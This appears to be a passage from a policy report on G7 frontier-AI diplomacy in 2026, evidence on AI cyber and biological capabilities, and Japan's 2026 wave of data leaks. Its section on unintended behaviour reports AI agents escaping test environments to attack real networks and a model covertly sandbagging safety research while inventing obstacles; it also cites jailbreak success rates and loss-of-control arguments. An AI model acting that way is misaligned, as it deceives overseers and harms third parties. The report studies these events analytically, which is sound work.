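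This plan is more detailed than anything 春夏冬 reports from the G7 meeting, and easier to carry out because the two countries already have testing institutes and secure channels. That advantage would be hard to extend to the whole G7, because France, Germany, Italy and Japan do not belong to the Five Eyes and would need another route for secret reports.

### What had changed by October

The official texts show that the concern moved from slow adoption to dangerous models. The last row relies on 春夏冬's account of the Japanese translation.

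| Text | Technology discussed | Main worries | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montréal declaration, December 2025 | AI | Too few skills, too little trust, slow adoption by small firms | Guides, tools and training |
| Paris declaration, May 2026 | AI systems and models | Design flaws, vulnerabilities, misuse | Talks on comparing risk-assessment frameworks |
| Évian leaders' statement, June 2026 | Frontier AI models | Possible risks, including to the financial sector | More discussion and information sharing in the finance track |
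| Chair's statement, October 2026 | Frontier AI models | Cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, misuse | A coordinated approach to risks and incidents; possible measures by developers |

The October statement repeats some of the Paris declaration almost word for word, including the sentence on the benefits of AI. France evidently started from the May text, which makes the changes more informative. The new statement replaced "design flaws" with unintended behaviour and loss of control, and added incidents to risks as a subject for information sharing. The June dispute probably explains little of the first change, since it was about jailbreaks and foreign users. The alarm in September is a better explanation, although the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

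The October text used more serious wording than the Paris one, but it took a weaker form. France may have been able to write about loss of control in October partly because, unlike in Paris, it did not need every government to approve each phrase.

Washington's main goal throughout was to stay ahead in AI. At a Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance had criticized Europe's focus on safety, and the Trump administration favoured light regulation. By July 2026 the administration was running what Axios called an "ad-hoc licensing regime" and deciding which foreigners could use the best models. President Trump had also signed an order that lets developers voluntarily show a powerful model to the government for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The administration had come to see frontier models as a security matter, but it wanted to control access to them itself.

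France and the EU wanted both access to American models and less dependence on them. The Commission was planning large European computing centres while it negotiated for access to Mythos. It also sent a delegation to Washington to prepare talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but ruled out bargaining over EU law. The October statement describes frontier AI as "inherently global", which suits this position because it implies that one country should not manage the risks alone.

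Canada's priorities changed the most. As host in December, it promoted AI for small businesses, and in Paris Solomon still focused on AI, quantum technology and competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *Canada pushes digital innovation agenda at G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting*. By late September he was calling AI safety a key government priority and proposing tests before release. Britain already had experience of such testing, and its priorities changed less. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027, which would take the subject to a group that includes China and India.

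Japan was the most consistent. The Montréal, Paris and October texts all mention the Hiroshima AI Process, but its role grew. In December the ministers valued its reporting framework for building users' trust. In May they called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessments more coherent, and by October the chair treated the process as a foundation for the G7's work on frontier AI.

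## What dangers did the ministers have in mind?

Public evidence on the dangers in the chair's statement is plentiful for cyberattacks and much thinner for chemical and biological weapons. The evidence on loss of control can be interpreted in very different ways. Some of the strongest evidence dates from November and December 2026, too late to have influenced the ministers.

### How an AI agent speeds up an attack

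To attack a company's network, an intruder looks for a weakness, gets into one machine, gains wider permissions and then moves towards whatever is worth stealing or damaging. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, so their time limited how many victims a gang could take on. An AI agent can read code, try an approach, look at the result and try again, day and night and against many targets at once. Even if it is no better than a human expert, a competent agent that is cheap to run lets criminals profit from attacking small firms that weren't worth a week of an expert's time.

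*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. It also cites real attacks. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that attackers had run almost entirely through AI, and by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Booz Allen works in cybersecurity and wants the United States to speed up its own AI attack and defence, so its conclusions need support from sources with less to gain.

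Three G7 governments had also raised concerns four months before the digital ministers met. They belong to the Five Eyes alliance, which issued its joint warning on 22 June, five days after the Évian summit.

### British tests on simulated networks

The best official measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32.

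AISI gave the strongest models in that test up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and found that they kept making progress as the token limit rose. A tester with a small budget may therefore underestimate a model, and an attacker with more money can get more out of it.

Because a weakly defended network is an easy target, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

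AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. The results therefore measure what the models can do, and the models might well refuse the same request from an ordinary customer. But the tests are a fair guide to what a criminal could do with a stolen copy or an equally capable model that has no safeguards. It is also hard to simulate a company whose staff might notice something odd and shut the system down.

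The institute published these results on 1 December, six weeks after the G7 meeting. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had already warned on 13 October that the country's cyber defences were "likely" to be breached, as Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

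### Tests on real products

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware as well as in simulations. Its FrontierCyber tests require a model to find flaws that nobody has reported before. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
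| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did at least twice as well at every difficulty level except the highest. In a separate set of scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The difficulty labels don't reliably predict how well a model does, though, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones.

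The last row of the table is the best evidence that strong defences still work. There were only seven Elite challenges, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on any fully hardened target. Few hospitals or small manufacturers have systems that well defended.

OpenAI reached a similar judgement about its own model, Astra, and put it in the "Critical" class for cybersecurity, which requires extra safeguards before release, according to SecurityWeek. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws by itself. The company also trained Astra to refuse more. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, so the company also monitors accounts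 and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

### The lag of open-weight models

Refusals and monitoring protect the public only while attackers can't get an equally good model that lacks these safeguards. The main way to get one is through an open-weight release, because the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both estimates are roughly half a year, and their agreement is more convincing because they come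 from different models and different tests.

The gap looks shorter for AI abilities in general. Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind. This may be because hacking is harder to copy than other skills, or because the indexes measure different things.

If downloadable models stay six or seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, anyone will be able to download a model that matches Astra's by about the summer of 2027. Defenders would have until then to prepare, which isn't much time for a hospital that replaces its computers every few years.

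Researchers at Anthropic think GLM-5.3 is already a serious problem. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic is criticizing a competitor's model and comparing it with its own, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3, on 17 September, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

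When the makers of a program publish a fix, they also reveal that it had a flaw, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on a widely used browser within that period for about $1,000 each. Almost any criminal could afford this work, which used to need a specialist.

### More flaws found, and more flaws to fix

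The number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The first number counts flaws that people found and reported, often so that the maker could repair them, rather than attacks. Most of the flaws were already in the software, and AI has made it easier to look for them. On this reading, the year's record number of vulnerabilities partly reflects more defensive work.

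The steady share still means that attackers exploit more flaws as the total grows. If they exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 for the same share of the 2025 total. The share may also rise later, since attackers sometimes first exploit a flaw long after its discovery.

Defenders also gain a great deal from the same models. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The project gave defenders the intended head start in the sense that they could search first. Defenders also have advantages that attackers lack, such as the full source code and permission to test the live system.

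Repairs have been slower. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). An AI model can produce a bug report in minutes, but somebody then has to check it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. A large company can put hundreds of engineers on this, but a small program that thousands of firms depend on may be maintained by two volunteers.

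The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had played down the cyber risks of open models, is still fairly hopeful. After a run of critical disclosures nicknamed "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign of "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to level off, though only after a long time. The problem for the G7 is the period before then, which favours countries that learn of flaws early and can get them fixed quickly.

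### Chemical, biological and radiological weapons

The other kind of misuse in the chair's statement is using AI to help make weapons. Researchers can't test this on anything like a cyber range, because nobody can ethically or legally ask a volunteer to make a weapon and see whether an AI model helps. They test substitutes instead, mainly knowledge and harmless laboratory work, and most of the published results are about biology.

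Knowledge tests have produced the more alarming results. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The answers are hard to find in a textbook and used to come from experienced colleagues. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, an old model by the standards of late 2026, scored almost 44%.

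Laboratory trials have so far been less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 beginners were randomly assigned to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted laboratory tasks chosen to resemble work with viruses. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, which was not a measurable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of uncertainty ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

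The two results are compatible because a model can correctly diagnose a failed experiment while a beginner still lacks the steady hands, patience and judgement to act on the diagnosis. The trial is limited as evidence about October 2026 because it used models from mid-2025, and today's are far stronger. Its participants were also beginners with a few weeks, whereas a state programme or a well-funded group could have trained scientists and several years. But success in harmless tasks might overstate the danger, because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and spread the agent.

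AI companies have mostly chosen caution. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons, although the company had not established that it would. This is a sensible way to treat a rare disaster, but it means the safeguards don't prove that the danger is real.

There is much less public evidence on chemical and radiological weapons than on biological ones. The main obstacle to making a radiological weapon is getting the radioactive material, and better advice does little to help with that. Some governments and companies have probably run tests that they keep secret, because a detailed account of what a model can do would also help people trying to build these weapons. The ministers may have known more than outsiders do, but the public evidence supports concern about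 biological weapons much better than it supports concern about the whole list.

### Unintended behaviour in 2026

When the ministers met in Paris in May, unintended behaviour by AI had been seen mostly in experiments. Over the summer, several AI agents took unauthorized actions that affected real people and systems.

According to Booz Allen, a model being tested in July discovered unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models for developers. Booz Allen classifies it as an example of offensive capability, but it is equally an example of unintended behaviour, since no criminal had asked for the break-in. The incident shows why the chair's statement could group cybersecurity with unintended behaviour.

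In August, Britain's AISI disclosed a similar incident, in which agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they used it against targets outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts this among several such incidents across the sector.

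AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them around 1 October, after tightening control over internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidering their design. If a specialist government institute with the national cyber agency nearby can lose track of its agents for a while, an ordinary company can too. This was part of what Narayan warned about on 13 October, when he wanted more action against unauthorized activity by AI agents.

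OpenAI's case was the closest in time to the ministers' meeting. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Eleven days is a long pause for a leading developer in a competitive field, so OpenAI evidently took the matter seriously. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

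Newer models do not necessarily behave worse. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket reports 34 warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one per 1,600 tasks and one per 740. Even at the lower rate, an agent that millions of people use every day would draw many serious warnings. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may recognize when it is being tested, in which case good results are a weaker guide to how it will behave in real use.

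OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), published on 4 November, two weeks after the G7 meeting, reported that the same model, Astra, did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks and changed only the stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when they described the work as improving AI abilities, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. Sol's results were essentially the same under both descriptions.

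The drop occurred alongside signs of ethical doubt in the model, for instance about teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The secrecy makes the result troubling, because the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The ministers could not have had this case in mind, though it fits their category of unintended behaviour better than most.

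### From misbehaviour to loss of control

None of these cases was a loss of control in the strict sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. AISI could end its tests, and OpenAI could halt its training, change the set-up and start again. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network has gone beyond its instructions, but its operators can still switch it off and help the victim.

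People can recover control with a switch only if somebody notices the problem, knows which copies of the model are involved and is willing to stop them, even if customers or a whole hospital depend on them. A 35-second shutdown is excellent protection against a fault that sets off an alarm, but it doesn't help if nobody sees the fault. OpenAI's November finding concerned the research that is supposed to reveal such faults, so it matters more than the small difference in scores might suggest.

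Some people who build these systems think the danger is near. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* newsletter. He judged current models to be low-risk, so his worry is about later models. His figure is a personal estimate because no experiment can measure this risk, and other specialists with the same facts give very different estimates.

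An AI system could resist being switched off without hating people or wanting power for its own sake. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to avoid interruption. Developers also train models by rewarding results, and they can't be sure they have rewarded honest work rather than the appearance of it. If models' abilities grow faster than the means of checking them, the first serious failure could involve a system too capable to correct.

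Sceptics dispute different steps of this argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that intelligence alone does not produce those drives. This is a good reply to science fiction but a weak one to Russell, whose robot has no survival instinct and resists being switched off only because that would stop it from doing its job.

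Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a stronger case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in work where mistakes could do serious harm, and to give a system real authority only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, so that a badly behaved system would fail early, while the damage was still small. People could meanwhile use ordinary safety engineering, such as narrow permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic loss of control as speculative, and they worry that drastic measures against it would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

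The events of 2026 support part of their account. Operators noticed several failures while they could still be contained, and responded much as engineers in other industries would, by fixing the problem and resuming work. But the Hugging Face case fits poorly with the idea that people will hand over authority step by step, because that model took access nobody had granted. A system can also only earn trust in small jobs if its behaviour there predicts its behaviour in large ones, and Astra's work on ordinary programming tasks gave no indication of how it would treat safety research.

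## How much did unauthorized access to Japanese companies' systems rise in 2026?

In April 2026, Japanese companies sent the country's privacy regulator 166 reports of personal data leaks through unauthorized access. They sent 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The number of break-ins probably rose much less steeply, because one break-in can lead to many reports, and a company may not report a June break-in until October.

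### The privacy regulator's monthly count

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会), publishes its figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. The commission counts each report in the month it first receives it, regardless of when the intrusion took place. Companies also report suspected leaks. The last column below is the number of reports divided by the number of days.

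| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports of leaks affecting over 1 million people | Reports with size unknown | Reports per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 | 51.9 |

The monthly total rose by 83% between April and September, with no sudden jump until the end. The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Reports of very large leaks grew even faster. The commission received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people in those 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Four of the 22 affected more than ten million people.

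The commission puts the total number of people in all these reports at about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population. That total includes a person once for each report, so someone whose data was breached at a restaurant, a shop and a car-sharing service counts three times. The 41 reports in the two largest size classes make up 2% of all reports but must cover at least 95 million of the 260 million.

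Banks, insurers and telecom companies often report leaks to the ministry that supervises them, and the commission's table also excludes those reports and the ones from government bodies. The series starts on 1 April, the first day of Japan's fiscal year, so it gives no comparison with 2025.

### The National Cybersecurity Office and the other official figures

On 26 October, the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates Japan's cyber defence, published a paper on data leaks caused by cyberattacks. According to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026), the office found that these leaks increased greatly in 2026, as did leaks of a million records or more. The victims were no longer mainly in information and communications. Attacks on web systems rose sharply in October and spread well beyond online shops, the usual targets.

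ScanNetSecurity gives no counts for these trends, so its summary is evidence of a rise but not of its size. The office's view is still a useful check on the commission's table, which omits banks and telecom companies. The office should have some knowledge of those companies, because since 8 October the government has asked ministries to send it details of cases.

The police figures show a much smaller increase, because they cover a different crime and an earlier period. According to *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像 ランサム被害は最多123件、入口はVPNと委託先* (春夏冬, 2026), companies and other organisations reported 123 ransomware attacks to the police in the first half of 2026, the highest half-year total since the statistics began in 2020. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. About 60% of the victims were small or medium-sized firms. *警察庁「令和8年警察白書」を全章横断 サイバー犯罪検挙1万5,108件で過去最多、ランサムウェアの被害226件*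 (三村, 2026) gives 226 cases for the whole of 2025, an average of 113 per half-year, so the total for the first half of 2026 was only about 9% above that average.

A much bigger official count put "acts of unauthorized access" in Japan at 7,190 in 2025, 34.2% more than in 2024, according to MLex's *Japan reports 34% jump in data breaches in 2025* (2026). This total is easy to misread because more than 85% of the acts targeted online banking or share-trading accounts. A thief who sells someone's shares using a stolen password is counted even without breaking into the broker's own systems. At most about 1,080 of the acts targeted anything else, and the count ends nine months before the autumn wave.

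Requests for help also rose. *サイバー対策の関係閣僚会議が初会合 首相、来週中に「緊急対策パッケージ」* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity advice desk at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-backed body, handled 162 consultations in July–September 2025 and 309 in the same months of 2026. The number almost doubled, but the desk only opened in April 2025, and some of the growth probably came from more companies learning that it existed. Consultations rose by just seven between the second and third quarters of 2026, so any surge in serious intrusions by the end of September had not yet appeared in the desk's figures.

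JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, issued an alert about the run of intrusions on 9 October but did not provide a statistic. It has kept updating the alert, which appears with those of other agencies on *サイバー対応特設サイト*, a special page about the intrusions run by the National Cybersecurity Office (国家サイバー統括室).

### The main victims

By early October the victims included companies that millions of Japanese people use every week. ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」* (2026) lists the car-sharing service Times Car first. The intruders obtained images of customers' driving licences, which caused a public outcry. A licence shows a name, face, address and date of birth, and a criminal could use a copy to pose as the customer. Most of these details stay the same for years, so a customer can't quickly change them like a stolen password.

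The barbecue chain Yakiniku King lost more than 10 million records. If each record belongs to a different person, the leak falls into the commission's top size class, which had only six reports in six and a half months. In a third case, at a subsidiary of the internet group GMO, criminals turned customers' loyalty points into cash. A theft like that may involve few records, but its victims lose money immediately, while many people in the Yakiniku King leak may never notice any harm.

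三村 (2026), in *政府、相次ぐ不正アクセスで関係省庁会議へ*, names the cloud provider IDCF, the discount chain MrMax and Daiwa Securities among the cases that preceded the government's meeting on 8 October. A cloud provider rents computers to other businesses, so an intrusion at one can make many of its customers check whether they have lost data too.

*【2026年最新】サイバー攻撃・情報漏洩の事例まとめ 事業停止・SaaS・認証・AI悪用から見る企業リスク* (三村, 2026) also lists the convenience-store account Lawson ID, the business news service NewsPicks and the karaoke company Daiichikosho. These firms have little in common except large numbers of customers and systems that anyone can reach over the internet. This fits the National Cybersecurity Office's description of the attacks, in which intruders systematically search public websites and apps for a way in, then look for a database and copy the personal data in it fairly quickly.

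春夏冬 reports that about 246,000 records may also have leaked from a shared government platform through a maintenance account.

### Why disclosures are not attacks

Nawa Toshio, a visiting researcher at Japan's Institute of Information Security, warned on 6 October against treating the growing number of announcements as a surge in attacks. In ＠IT's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因* (2026), Nawa points out that some companies had only just discovered older intrusions, while others were adding to earlier announcements as they learned more. A single break-in at a shared contractor or service may also lead several companies to announce leaks.

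Old intrusions can stay hidden because an intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee. For this reason, *2026年 国内のサイバー攻撃や不正アクセスによる大規模な個人情報漏洩の事例 まとめ* (三村, 2026) gives both the date each of 16 large cases happened and the date the company disclosed it. Kawaguchi Hiroshi, another expert whom ＠IT interviewed, said the weaknesses in the victims' systems had existed for months or years. Intruders could therefore have used some of them long before September.

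In early November ＠IT reported that the retailer Muji's leak had widened, and that intruders might also have reached its online store and customers' card details. A count of headlines would include Muji twice because of this revised announcement. In the same week, the payment company GMO Payment Gateway announced a possible leak of 69 items, including prepaid card numbers. The count would give this the same weight as Yakiniku King's 10 million records.

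Break-ins at contractors inflate the counts most, because the contractor and its clients all report the same leak. Suppose a small company runs booking software for five restaurant chains and stores the details of 300,000 customers for each, with no overlap. An intruder breaks in once, in June, and copies everything. The software company notices in late September. In October it and all five chains report the leak to the commission and post notices on their websites. In November three of the chains post a second notice after learning that the intruder had also taken telephone numbers.

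| What one might count | Number | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins | 1 | June |
| Reports to the commission | 6 | October |
| Public notices | 9 | October and November |
| People whose data the intruder took | 1.5 million | June |
| People in the reports, added together | 3 million | October |

The software company reports all 1.5 million customers and the chains report them again, so the total number of people doubles. The October count rises by six reports, one of them in the category above a million people, although nobody broke in that month. The commission warns in a note to its table that a contractor and its client may both report the same event.

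Careful counting can remove some of the repetition. Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) counted 559 publicly disclosed incidents in Japan in 2025, or about 1.5 a day. The company treats a first notice and its follow-ups as one incident and ignores cases known only from press reports. It would merge the three November notices in the example with the earlier ones. But it has also begun to count organisations whose data leaks through another party, so it would probably still count the one break-in as six incidents. It sometimes adds old cases when companies disclose them late, so its totals for past months can change.

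### How much of the rise is firm

The increase from April to September is the easier part to believe because it was gradual, appeared in almost every month, and came before the government's public warnings. Reports about shared contractors and old intrusions presumably also arrived in the spring, so they can explain the growth only if their share of the total rose. Their share may have risen in September, when companies filed 57 reports in which they could not yet give the size of the leak, up from 15 in August.

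October is harder to judge because the authorities were urging companies to check for intrusions. The commission issued a warning on 7 October. Six bodies, including the National Cybersecurity Office, the Financial Services Agency and JPCERT/CC, issued theirs two days later, as 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー被害の相談先と注意喚起を1ページに 個人・事業者の別を明示* (2026) reports. Some companies may well have checked old access records after a warning and found intrusions from the summer. Others may have reported a mere suspicion to be safe. In 197 of the 830 October reports, nearly a quarter, the company did not know how many people were affected.

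To explain the whole jump from September's rate to October's, repeats and late discoveries would have to make up about 80% of the October reports, even if September had none. A single large cloud provider with hundreds of business customers could produce a good part of those repeats and late discoveries. E-Store, which provides software for online shops and appears among Mimura's large cases of 2026, also has business customers. So they could explain the jump, and the commission's table has no column that would rule this out.

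The technical findings suggest, though, that many companies suffered separate break-ins. According to 日本時事新聞, the IPA found that attackers in the published cases mainly got in through applications and services exposed to the internet, or through stolen or misused accounts. It could not trace the attacks to a flaw in any one product. On 13 October, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, identified another method, in which attackers take apart a company's public Android app to learn how to attack the server behind it. Attackers have to do this separately for each company. The National Cybersecurity Office had also confirmed intrusions through contractors with weaker security, so both patterns occurred, but neither agency gave the proportion of each.

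Duplicate reports have less effect on the figures for the largest leaks. In 16 days of October, the commission received 22 reports of leaks affecting more than a million people, compared with five in all of September. Even if each leak was reported twice, once by a company and once by its contractor or client, 11 separate leaks would remain. Some of those could still be old intrusions, but the National Cybersecurity Office also found a strong rise in leaks of this size.

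Reports of leaks rose by about 80% between April and September, and very large leaks became much more common in October. The number of attacks probably rose too. The fivefold figure for October measures how fast reports arrived, so it does not show that attacks increased fivefold.

Three weeks after the count stopped on 16 October, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told a meeting of ministers that intrusions and leaks were still occurring one after another, according to 首相官邸's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026). At the first of these meetings, on 26 October, she had ordered ministers to collect information quickly from victims in every industry they supervise, as 首相官邸's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026) records. The government will probably hear about more intrusions as a result, even if attacks don't increase, so later totals will be harder to compare with earlier ones.

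### Other countries

The nearest comparison is with South Korea, but only for 2025. Companies and other organisations there reported 2,383 intrusions that year, up about 26% from 1,887 in 2024, according to Digital Today (2026). Japan's cases rose 34.2% in the same year, but most of them were thefts from bank and share-trading accounts, so the two percentages don't show which country's companies suffered more.

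## Was AI behind the attacks on Japanese companies?

Attackers used AI in at least some of the attacks. In October 2026, investigators found AI attack tools on servers that intruders had used to target Japanese companies, and eight of the targets had already announced data leaks. Nobody has shown that AI was used in most of the year's intrusions, although Japan's National Cybersecurity Office thinks the attackers probably use it.

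Nearly all the technical evidence comes from firms that sell security services and gain when customers worry about AI. GMO Cybersecurity, which made the main discovery in Japan, had announced in July a security platform based on frontier AI, according to クラウド Watch's *GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ、フロンティアAIとホワイトハッカーの知見を掛け合わせたセキュリティ特化AI基盤を構築* (2026). This is a reason to separate what each firm saw from what it concluded, and to look for official confirmation.

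### Conclusions from announcements and logs

The first detailed analysis appeared on 7 October on the blog of Macnica, a technology distributor with a security research centre. Sejiyama Yutaka (瀬治山豊) of Macnica wrote it with Sato Motohiko of Itochu Cyber & Intelligence and Hasegawa Yosuke of Secure Sky Technology. *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (瀬治山, 2026) counted 119 publicly announced thefts of personal data from Japanese organisations' web systems between January and 6 October, compared with 84 in all of 2025 and 62 in 2024. Eighty-one of the 119 became public in July or later.

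This count treats a break-in at a contractor as one case, however many clients announce it, which avoids one distortion in the privacy regulator's figures. But it leaves out ransomware and other cases that Sejiyama attributed to different attackers, such as phishing against hotels. The remaining cases resemble one another partly because of how they were selected, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a common culprit.

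The three specialists then sorted the 81 recent cases by how the intruder got in. According to ITmedia AI＋'s *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026), nine involved a vulnerability in widely used software, four a weakness in accounts or logins, and three a flaw specific to one website. In the other 65 cases, about four-fifths of the sample, the victims had published too little to support any theory about the method, whether it involves AI or not.

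The specialists found no log or other trace that proved the use of AI, but they thought its use was harder to deny than to accept. They argued that the attackers were searching a very wide range of systems for any weakness they could exploit, which people could not realistically do by hand. The attacked systems also included some that seemed hardly worth a skilled criminal's time, such as a library catalogue, the seat reservations for a sightseeing train and the bookings for a university's seminar house.

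Criminals have long used ordinary scanning programs to automate such searches, so a wide search alone does not require AI. But the specialists had also seen attackers look for faults in the design of individual sites, and ordinary scanners are much less useful for that because they mostly check a fixed list of known problems. The specialists had seen no sign of AI discovering and exploiting a "zero-day", a vulnerability that the software's makers did not yet know about.

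Macnica also published a list of internet addresses behind some of the attacks, which let other firms check their own records. Cyber Security Cloud, a company that protects websites, did so two days later. Its *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026) describes what looked like a single attacker who made more than 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, and did this several times. That is about four requests per address, so a defence that blocks addresses after too many requests might not block any of them.

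The attacker's speed is weak evidence of AI, because a simple script can easily send one request every two seconds. The order of events is better evidence. The attacker first tried to get around a login page, then logged in with their own account, and then looked for a way to steal other customers' loyalty points. They seemed to choose each step after reading the site's response to the last one. Cyber Security Cloud described this behaviour as "like an AI agent". Its caution is right, because a patient person with good scripts could leave much the same record.

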